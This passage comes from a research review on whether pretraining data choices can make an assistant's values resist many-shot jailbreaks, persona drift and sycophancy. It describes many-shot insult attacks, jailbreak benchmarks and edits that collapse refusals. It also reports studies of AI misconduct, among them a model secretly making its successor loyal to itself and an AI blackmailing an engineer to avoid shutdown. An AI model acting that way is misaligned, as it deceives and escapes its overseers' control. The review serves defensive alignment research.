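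Megadocs closely resemble the biography documents with several paragraphs about the same person, which taught a model to follow its context even when the context was wrong. If the rephrasings are consistent, megadocs might have the same effect at a larger scale. Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured prediction error and performance on general benchmarks but did not test knowledge conflicts, so this is only a prediction. It is worth testing before developers adopt the method widely, because a change meant to improve data efficiency could also make trained values easier to override.

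More repetition does not always change behaviour. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) inserted strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The share of natural passages preceded by a string started at about half and fell steadily to zero. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but accuracy when given examples did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as choosing or transforming a word, and had a lower perplexity (14.1 compared with 14.9).

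Disabling the strongest induction heads reduced that model's score on those tasks by 19.5%, but reduced the score of the model trained with copied strings by only 14.5%. Sabry and Belz conclude that data can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. Similarly, a corpus that produces weaker induction heads might do nothing to protect politeness. Ordinary text already has plenty of repetition, which may be why adding more had so little effect.

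### Which passages teach a model to use its context?

Researchers have looked for the parts of a corpus that matter most for in-context learning, instead of changing the whole corpus. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (2023), Han, Simig and colleagues searched 2.5 million training sequences of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, for those whose gradients best matched the gradients from prompts with worked examples. They then briefly trained the model further on no more than 2,000 of these sequences.

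In the best case, accuracy at detecting spam messages was 64.7% after training on the selected sequences and 46.6% after the same amount of training on random ones. Most gains were much smaller, and the researchers reported the best of up to five rounds of selection, which favours their method. Performance without examples in the prompt hardly changed, so the training seems to have mainly affected in-context learning.

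The selected sequences were no closer in subject to the tasks than random ones. They contained more rare words, and their distant context was less helpful for predicting the next token. Han and colleagues suggest that such passages are useful because the model has to work out which parts of the context are relevant. The finding about rare words fits the character experiments, but its connection with burstiness is unclear. Han and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both measured how steeply word frequencies fall within a sequence, but Han's team interpreted a flatter distribution as less bursty and Zhao's team interpreted it as more bursty. The distribution could be flatter because the sequence has many different rare words or because it repeats a few of them, so a developer who cares about burstiness should count the repeats directly.

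The same search could in principle start from many-shot prompts. A developer would look for the training passages that most increase the probability of an insult after a run of insults, then remove them. Han and colleagues needed about a week on 32 graphics processors for each task to search only 3% of the training data. They also added helpful passages and never tested removal. Removing passages might achieve little if the rest of the corpus trains the same behavior.

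Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of parallel structures in training text in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same sequence that follow a similar template, such as "flew to Madrid on Monday" and, a page later, "drove to Lyon on Friday". To find these pairs, they trained a small model briefly on earlier phrases and checked whether it then predicted a later one better. They replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text.

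The targeted noise reduced in-context accuracy, measured as the margin above chance with 64 to 128 examples, by an average of 51%. The same amount of noise at random places reduced it by less than 2%. Fine-tuning worked equally well after either kind of noise, so the models could still learn the tasks through weight updates. The drop was proportionally smaller in larger models. The margin fell from 17.3 to 5.1 points in the smallest model and from 38.7 to 24.0 points in the largest.

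This is the best evidence that changing real text can weaken learning from a long list of examples. It also shows why it would be difficult to weaken only some kinds of learning. When the researchers left exact repetitions intact and disrupted only looser parallels, the models' margin on a copying task still fell by 82%, so disrupting one kind of pattern evidently weakened the models' use of another. A developer who disrupted only runs of rude replies might also weaken translation from examples, though conduct could be easier to isolate than copying.

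The method also does more than remove patterns, because random endings teach a model that patterns in its context do not hold. A developer starting from scratch could instead leave the endings out of the training signal, as Şahin and colleagues did with repeated pairs. That would avoid training the model to write nonsense, but the effect might be smaller.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have changed repetition, document order or packing in a corpus and then measured many-shot attacks or persona drift. The closest is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), by Chang, Kuo and colleagues. They took 1-billion-parameter base models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three runs per recipe that differed only in random seed. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training with different seeds, which made 150 models, and recorded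 how often each one failed to refuse each of 3,211 prompts.

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on jailbreaks in almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for different runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Changing the data therefore affected which jailbreaks worked little more than repeating pretraining with a new seed did. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control particular weaknesses through the corpus. But the correlation doesn't measure how often a model fails overall. It could be just as high if one model failed twice as often as the other on every prompt, so the result leaves open whether data can make a model more resistant in general.

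Comparing one model pretrained on altered data with one pretrained on ordinary data would prove very little. A convincing test needs several pretraining runs for each version of the data.

Researchers could start with Pythia without pretraining new models. Its developers trained each of eight model sizes on both the Pile and a deduplicated copy, which gives eight pairs to compare. Researchers could give both members of a pair the same post-training and then run the insult test. Pythia's context window of 2,048 tokens would hold perhaps 20 to 40 short dialogues, enough to estimate a slope but too few for a full attack. Another limitation is that deduplication mainly changes repetition across the corpus, not within a sequence. Aoyama and colleagues point out that Pythia's public checkpoints start early enough to show induction heads forming. OLMo's first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens,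 which is probably too late for that, but its later checkpoints could be starting points for experiments with midtraining data.

A purpose-built test would cost more, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it. Zhao and colleagues trained each model for 40 hours on 128 GPUs, so three runs with documents in random order and three with related documents grouped together would take about 31,000 GPU-hours. Each 8,192-token sequence would hold about 80 dialogues. Models the size of Zhao and colleagues' may be too weak to stay in character during a drift test, so the test might need a model closer to Shi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter one. That model took nine days to train on 128 GPUs, and its code is public.

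Researchers could sensibly start by training models on related documents, which is known to increase the use of context. If these models follow false passages more often but are no easier to make rude, the balance between context and memory for facts probably has little to do with conduct. If they also become rude after fewer examples, researchers would have a reason to try the harder experiment of changing the statistics in the opposite direction.

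## Does putting the desired values into pretraining data make them harder to override?

Developers could also change what a model learns about the assistant from the text, without changing repetition or word frequencies. This version of the proposal aims for stronger values. Several teams have tried it on language models with billions of parameters, so there is more direct evidence for it than for changing data statistics. However, almost none of that evidence comes from tests with long prompts that work against the desired value.

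The idea goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), who tried in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* to make models produce fewer falsehoods, offensive comments and other things people object to. Their best method was conditional training, in which a reward model (a model that predicts human preferences) scores the text and the language model learns to predict text given its score. The language model still learns from offensive text, but only as an example of low-scoring writing. Conditional training cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts chosen to provoke it, and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on human feedback.

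### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining text contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels in which computers turn against their crews. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text affects how a model acts when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion. One model got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI acted well in the documents given to one of these models and badly in those given to the other.

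The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not the rest.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
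| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the difference remained after identical post-training. When told in the system prompt to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average scores on general capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, though some of that could be chance because there was only one training run per condition.

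None of these questions came with examples of an AI misbehaving, so the result mainly concerns the model's starting expectation. Going from 45% to 9% cuts the odds of a misaligned choice about eightfold. If each bad example in a prompt multiplied the odds by five, an attacker would need only one or two more examples to make up the difference. (This treats an average over many questions as a single probability, so it is only a rough guide.)

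OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports less encouraging results with the same documents. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of them before its reasoning training. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't interfere with the comparison. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the documents had the expected effects, but smaller ones. On more realistic chat and agent tasks, it made no consistent difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. In the chat tests, training on either set of documents worked at least as well as training on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may matter more than which choice the fictional AI makes.

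### An assistant that comments on what it reads

Those documents describe the AI as a character from someone else's point of view. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pretraining text written in the assistant's own voice. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects a character the model has already learned. If so, developers could write the character they want into the pretraining corpus.

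The researchers started with 500 billion tokens of text and used a classifier to score each document's harmfulness from 0 to 5. They selected every document that scored 3 or more, plus an equal amount of harmless text, for a total of 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the original set. For each one, another language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection on it. The model was guided by a constitution, a numbered list of the values the assistant should have. The researchers inserted the reflection at that point, after a special token that stood for the assistant. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

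The classifier often flagged harmless documents. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents with the top score, it judged 61% of them benign. The researchers accepted this because a false alarm only adds a reflection to harmless text, while a harmful document that the classifier misses gets no reflection.

They compared five versions of the training data:

| Version | Harmful documents | Reflections |
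|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Kept | None |
| Filtered | Excluded from the training signal | None |
| Early | Kept | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Kept | Only in midtraining |
| Early and late | Kept | In both stages |

The late model learned from the same reflections as the early one. Its midtraining data repeated the selected documents, but only the reflections counted towards its training error. All five models then had the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations, in which the assistant's replies also included first-person reflections. The researchers ran the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens and with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens.

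At the larger scale, the two models that had reflections from the start followed the constitution best, especially on harder questions. They also made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI finds that the trial results for a life-saving drug were fabricated, and it can either report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The two models with reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest.

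The early model's advantage over the late one in avoiding risky choices grew from about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale to 19 at the larger, and from about 7 points to 14 on the harder constitution questions. If later text erased early values, more pretraining should have reduced the advantage. But two scales are not enough to establish a trend, especially since model size and the amount of data increased together.

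The researchers also measured these choices by the probability the models gave each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. A model that gives the most probability to the honest option on a questionnaire might still behave differently in conversation.

Jailbreak resistance followed a different pattern. All three models with reflections resisted attacks better than the two without, but the late model did at least as well as the early one. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals that models learn in post-training. That would help developers, since midtraining data are much easier to change than pretraining data.

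The eight jailbreak benchmarks covered plain harmful requests, persuasive rewording, role-play, text optimised to defeat refusals, and an attacker model that keeps revising its request. None filled the prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving or measured persona drift over a long conversation. The results therefore show that the reflections helped against single, cleverly written requests, which is only part of the proposal's aim.

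### Connecting the assistant to the persona

A persona in the pretraining data helps only if the model treats the assistant that users talk to as that persona. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding. To test it, they repeated post-training with the same requests but replaced the answers in the persona's voice with the original ones from public datasets. The early model's advantage on risky dilemmas appeared only when the answers matched the persona. Using the same assistant token in pretraining and post-training made little difference, so persona binding seems to depend more on what the assistant says and how it says it than on the token.

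In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The vanilla model then never cited that article, but the early model cited it 21% as often as it did after full post-training. So something the early model learned only in pretraining carried over to the assistant. But citing a rule is easier than following it, so this is only weak evidence about how the model would behave.

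The connection was also fragile. When the researchers altered the finished models in ways that disrupt refusals, jailbreak resistance collapsed in all of them, and the models with reflections lost the most. The early models kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas, although their scores fell too. Even ordinary further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

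Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. In a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had evidently tied some of the model's good behaviour to the Claude character.

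This matters for override because a many-shot prompt can lead the model to infer that it is writing a different character's lines. Even thorough training on the polite character then helps little.

### When to introduce the values

The advantage of starting early is less clear in other experiments. When Tice and colleagues added their good examples only during the last 1% of training before post-training, the final model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time. The rate was 13.2% when the examples were added throughout, but that model was trained on about ten times as many synthetic tokens. Before post-training, adding the examples late had the larger effect.

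*Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) rewrote harmful web text to explain what was wrong with it. In one format, a parent and child discuss a troubling idea, and the parent explains why people should understand it but not copy it. The researchers also added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and marked harmful passages with a special token. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses that token to discard continuations that the model rates as likely to be harmful.

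Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same data to test timing. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after instruction tuning. More safety data can't explain this, because models that started later saw less of it. After further training on school mathematics, however, introducing the data from the start or after 20% worked best, and with SafeBeam decoding, introducing it from the start was always best.

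The model trained only on safe text, without the safety data, was the least safe before instruction tuning. A model may need some knowledge of harmful behaviour to recognise and reject it, which would also help explain why filtering had less effect than good examples did in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

Much of the disagreement about timing may come from differences in what the researchers measured. Inserting the data early helped most with choices between competing values, while inserting it late was often enough for refusals. Politeness under a many-shot attack could resemble either, because it is a matter of character, as those choices are, but an attacker is trying to get past it, as with a refusal.

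### When later training disagrees

Values that a model learns from documents can disappear quickly with further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated compassion for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers about the same subject. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so quantity may explain some of the difference. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

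In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later examples contradict the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by hiring the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

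The researchers then replaced 164 of those decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked about the charter in an ordinary chat, it still answered correctly and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who checked the model's values only by asking about them would have missed the change.

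The other 8,028 decisions were not evidence for either approach, so the 164 conflicting ones were enough to reverse the model's behaviour. Many-shot prompts often contain more than 164 examples. If reading examples is roughly equivalent to fine-tuning on them, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues argued for many-shot attacks, a prompt might reverse a midtrained value too. Baines and colleagues did not test this. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning repeats each example several times and changes the weights. A made-up charter is also probably easier to displace than a familiar value like politeness.

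Their results also suggest that such documents should demonstrate the desired behavior rather than describe it. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in midtraining but not in fine-tuning. Midtraining raised the largest model's compliance with those two from 19% to 53%, but the gain shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of the clauses with general descriptions. So documents that show an assistant staying polite when insulted would probably teach politeness better than documents that say the assistant is polite.

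Anthropic's results are more favourable. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic uses such documents in training Claude. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that later training also encouraged good behaviour. Midtraining seems to work well when later training supports it and poorly when even a small part of later training contradicts it, and a hostile prompt is more like training that contradicts it.

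Durable values could also be a problem if they are the wrong ones, because they would be harder to correct. In the online discussion *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, one participant worries that this kind of training could produce distrustful characters and implant them more deeply than post-training would, but calls the evidence for this weak.

### Would each bad example count for less?

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of override by context. They divided pretraining documents into segments of about 100 words and inserted a short verdict after each one: "Safe", or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. After an unsafe verdict, they added a token that marks where the model should stop writing. Post-training used the same format. The models therefore learned to check text as they wrote it.

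The researchers then wrote the beginning of a harmful reply and had each model continue it. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model produced harmful continuations less often than either a model with standard safety training or the one from *Safety Pretraining*. It also did better than a model trained to give verdicts only in post-training. That model recognised about 80% of unsafe replies, compared with 91% for the model trained to give verdicts from pretraining onward, and it more often stopped giving verdicts under attack.

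In this test, as in a many-shot attack, the bad text is presented as the assistant's own words, but it is only part of one reply rather than hundreds of complete ones. The protection also comes partly from a learned habit of stopping, which would help less against rudeness than against dangerous instructions.

A model trained on the reflections in Minder and colleagues' data might learn more generally that the preceding text is weak evidence about the assistant's character, though this is an untested inference. In ordinary text, a hateful passage makes another hateful sentence more likely, but in their corpus the assistant responds thoughtfully whether the passage before it is hateful or harmless. In the Bayesian account, learning this would lower the likelihood ratio of each bad example. With starting odds of one in a million, cutting the ratio from 5 to 1.05 would raise the number of examples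 needed to bring out a rude assistant from nine to more than 280.

This could also be fairly selective. A reflection has to fit the subject of the passage, so the model still needs the context to know what the text is about, and only has to stop using it as a guide to how the assistant behaves. Consistent with this, using reflections only with harmful documents or only with harmless ones weakened both constitution following and jailbreak resistance in the smaller models. That result could have other causes, such as the narrower range of text.

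The main difficulty is that the hateful passages were other people's writing, whereas the insults in a many-shot attack appear as the assistant's own replies. Each pretraining document contained only one reflection, and the post-training conversations had only one turn, so the models never saw the assistant recover from its own bad behaviour. They could learn to ignore rudeness from strangers while still treating a rude assistant reply as strong evidence of how the assistant behaves. Such a reply might even count for more than before, as Wolf and colleagues conjectured about post-training. To address this, the data would also need conversations in which the assistant recovers from its own bad replies, like those Ackerman and Panickssery used in fine-tuning.

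Researchers could test much of this with existing models. Minder and colleagues have released their models, but trained them on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, which fit only about 20 short dialogues. The models from Tice and colleagues are also public and can handle 16,384 tokens, or about 160 dialogues. Researchers could run the insult test on both sets and compare each model's curve with that of the matching model trained on ordinary text. Documents about well-behaved AIs would probably make the first insult less likely without changing the slope. If the reflections also flattened the slope, that would be the first sign that pretraining data can reduce the influence of each bad example.

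## What useful adaptation would be lost?

People often want context to override training. A shop puts its new returns policy in the prompt, and the assistant has to quote it even if the model memorised the old one. An editor pastes in twenty corrected sentences so that the model will use the house style instead of its own. A user points out that a sum is wrong and wants it corrected. A model that gave less weight to everything in its context would do worse in all of these cases, and it would also be less likely to follow any safety instructions placed there.

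### Examples that correct a habit

Many uses of in-context learning don't override anything the model has learned. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) first systematically studied prompts with hundreds of examples and found substantial gains, according to *AdapShot* (2026). In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama models sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The smaller model's accuracy rose until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples per category (roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total), then levelled off. Translation improved only slightly, probably because the models had already learned it in pretraining. Sorting bank questions doesn't contradict anything a model has learned, so these gains don't show how much it would lose by resisting its context.

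Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of override more directly in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They edited pictures so that a familiar object had an unfamiliar property, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answered "2", as they had learned about birds. When the prompt included 16 other pictures with correct answers, the largest model (235 billion parameters) improved its accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. A model that resisted its context more would mainly lose the gain on edited pictures, so a test with ordinary pictures would hardly show the loss.

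Override had a downside here too, because the examples in the prompt made the two largest models 6 or 7 points worse at counting legs in ordinary pictures. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less from the examples. Similarly, smaller Claude models needed more examples before an attack worked.

Researchers can test override in text by swapping labels, so that the examples call every good film review negative. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that models had more trouble with swapped labels than with labels unrelated to the task, presumably because the labels' learned meaning interfered. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models followed the swapped labels about half the time on two sentiment tasks, as often as they would by guessing. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate is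 always zero because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested could learn swapped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. Resistance to context already varies from task to task, which is mildly encouraging for selective weakening.

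Ordinary post-training seems to have reduced this flexibility. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish using examples to bring out an existing ability from using them to steer a model away from its expectations, for instance to predict a particular person's opinions. They compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On tasks that required steering, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general capability tests, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 and lowered it in 2. A developer who relied on capability tests would therefore miss the loss.

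Fine-tuning doesn't have to make models less steerable. Sorensen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on sequences that each held many answers from one source, often a single person, and these models usually stayed as steerable as before. In these sequences, earlier answers helped to predict later ones, much as repeated paragraphs did in the biography experiment. So the statistical pattern that led models to rely on a false biography also helps them adapt to an individual user.

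### Newer documents, corrections and safety instructions

In the biography experiment, facts that appeared more often in training were harder to override. The same effect could protect outdated facts when a retrieved document corrects them. Suppose a prime minister leaves office after ten years, just after a model's training data ends. The training data names the old prime minister many times, and only a retrieved news story names the new one. A model that favors its most familiar facts would be less likely to give the new name, even though many users will ask about the change.

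Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* by giving four open models a reference note, often taken from Wikipedia, after a wrong answer. Each model then corrected, on average, between 54% and 64% of its mistakes. The models also abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence and asked "Are you sure?"

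The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under this kind of pressure. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 gave up correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown evidence. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had found the same problem with training that only rewards resistance.

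Some frontier models may already have lost some of their ability to accept corrections in context. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added suggested answers to factual questions, half of which the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but this resistance also makes it much harder to correct.

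Safety instructions depend on context in the same way. An operator, meaning a company that builds a product on someone else's model, may write a safety policy into the system prompt. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the system prompt more reliably when a user contradicts it. This training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the prompt contained a safety policy. The written warning that nearly stopped a many-shot attack on Claude 2.0 was also text in the context. Weakening the influence of all context would make these defences less effective, along with the attacks.

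### The trade-off in Azizian and Hasan's theory

Azizian and Hasan derived a more general drawback of changing the training distribution. They treat pretraining data as a mixture of tasks. Each task θ comes from a distribution π and produces a sequence of examples. In the simplest case, θ is the slope of a line and the sequence lists points near that line. The model learns to predict each next item without being given θ, so it must infer the task from the examples.

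Their first result concerns task selection. Let θ* be the true task and T the number of examples in the context. For an ideal predictor, the expected distance between the inferred task and the true one is at most

(1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ) × T) × log(1/π(θ*))

plus terms of order log(T)/T that hardly depend on π. Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to the definition of distance. The important part is log(1/π(θ*)), which is large when the true task is very unlike those in training. A heavy-tailed π gives unusual tasks more probability, so the model can identify them from fewer examples.

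For a task at θ* = 10, ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 100 if π is a normal distribution and about 9 if π is a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. With the normal distribution, it would then take about eleven times as many examples to bring this term down to the same size.

The second result concerns generalisation, meaning how well a model trained on N sampled tasks does on other tasks from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, for small δ, the gap between its average error on new data and its training error is at most a constant times

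L × √T × (1 + A√T + BT) / (δ^(1/q) × √N)

L measures how sensitive the model is to a single item in its context, A how strongly the task shapes the data, and B how strongly earlier items influence later ones. The bound depends on the tails of π through q, the highest moment of π known to be finite (the largest q for which the average of |θ|^q is finite). Heavier tails mean a smaller q. With δ = 0.01, the factor 1/δ^(1/q) is 10 for q = 2 and about 1.6 for q = 10. Because the bound shrinks only with √N, the q = 2 case would need about 40 times as many training tasks to match the q = 10 case, again leaving out constants.

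Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts. On regression tasks, light tails worked best when the test tasks resembled the training tasks, and heavy tails worked best when the test tasks were very different. Heavy tails lost this advantage when there were few training tasks. In another experiment, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when dependence between items was strong, but barely changed it when dependence was weak.

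If this carries over to text, imitating a rude assistant is one of the unusual tasks in the tail, along with using a rare dialect or a company's private file format. A thinner tail would make all three slower to learn. A developer could instead lower π only for rude characters, but as in the Bayesian account, the number of examples needed to learn such a character would grow only with the logarithm of its rarity.

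The theory can't guarantee resistance either. Both results are upper bounds on error, so they show that a model learns at least this well, while a defender would need a lower bound showing that it learns no faster. The experiments also used numerical tasks, and web text contains so many tasks that heavy tails may do little harm there.

### Can a model resist only where it should?

The best evidence for selective resistance comes from Ackerman and Panickssery, who combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation. The company hosting the model sanitises user input by removing the special tokens that mark each speaker, so an attacker has to make up labels for the fake dialogue. The table gives the share of appropriate replies after the longest attacks, averaged over two judge models.

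| Attack | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |

Sanitisation alone stopped the attacks with harmful requests but not the insults. It may work less well in stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their 8-billion-parameter model couldn't interpret unfamiliar labels. In the tests on Claude 2.0, such labels had made the attack slightly more effective.

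The fine-tuned model became less likely to refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and its score on a standard conversation test hardly changed (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85). The puzzle on which its in-context learning had held up contained no instructions, only strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "evens" and "odds".

But nothing in the model's training conflicts with turning a 1 into "odds", so the puzzle only tests learning a new pattern, which doesn't require overriding anything the model was trained to do. In two open models, Shapira and colleagues found the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that did most to make the model defer to users' false claims, and set them to zero. The models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples, but they became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A model could therefore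 pass the puzzle of ones and zeros and still be harder to correct than before. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't test corrections, so their result shows that the model treats insults differently from new patterns, but not that it treats them differently from useful overrides.

Besides the similar power laws, other evidence suggests that the two abilities share circuits. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the sharing is substantial but incomplete. Ma and colleagues found that 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding to pressure were also among the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to block attacks by adding vectors to the model's activations, but every version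 either had too little effect or also disturbed ordinary in-context learning.

Shared circuits don't rule out selective training, because training can change the circuits. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure and accept evidence at the same time, it improved at both on three of four datasets. On questions about obscure people and things, it gave in 47 points less often and corrected itself 13 to 20 points more often. But joint training improved Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well, on only one dataset. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the measured trade-off also depends on how much a model may write before it answers.

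These experiments all concern facts. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deferring on facts shares a mechanism with flattering a user's work or moral views, even though all three count as sycophancy. Politeness under a many-shot attack may differ from all three. If so, it could be easier to protect than these experiments suggest, but researchers would have to test it separately.

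### Training on value conflicts

Developers can make resistance selective by training only on prompts where the context conflicts with a value. The data must show which part of the context the model should ignore, and pairs of prompts do this well. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a plain question with the same question plus a hint that the user prefers a wrong answer. The model is then trained to answer the version with the hint as it answered the plain one. For politeness, a developer could ask the model how long to boil an egg, then train it to give the same polite reply when three hundred insults precede the question.

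Such pairs only teach a model what to ignore. As the experiments on persuasion show, the data also need cases where the context should change the answer, preferably ones that look similar to these pairs. A prompt could combine the insults with a new fact about egg sizes, so that the right reply uses the fact and leaves out the rudeness. The equivalent pretraining text would show people who change their minds when shown evidence but stay polite.

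The developer must decide in advance which values to protect and write example conflicts for each. But these examples may not have to cover every subject. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions to train models to favour one side of a disagreement over values. The preference carried over to subjects left out of training and to open-ended answers.

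### Training models to weigh who is speaking

A developer could also teach a model that some speakers have more authority than others. Guo and colleagues rank the system prompt first, then the developer's message, the user's message and finally the output of tools such as search engines. The model works down the ranking, keeping a set of acceptable replies:

new set = old set ∩ replies that satisfy the next instruction

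The model follows both the system prompt and the user when it can, and otherwise follows the system prompt. For example, if the system prompt demands French and the user asks for a joke, the user gets a joke in French. If the user asks for English, the model keeps to French.

Training a model to prioritize instructions by their source requires data in which the source, not the content, determines which instruction the model should follow. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates such data by assigning one of two conflicting instructions to the system and the other to the user, then swapping them. Guo and colleagues instead used simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model wrote messages designed to make the trained model fail. They added tasks in which the secret was not confidential, because a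 model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever it saw a password. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the trained model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

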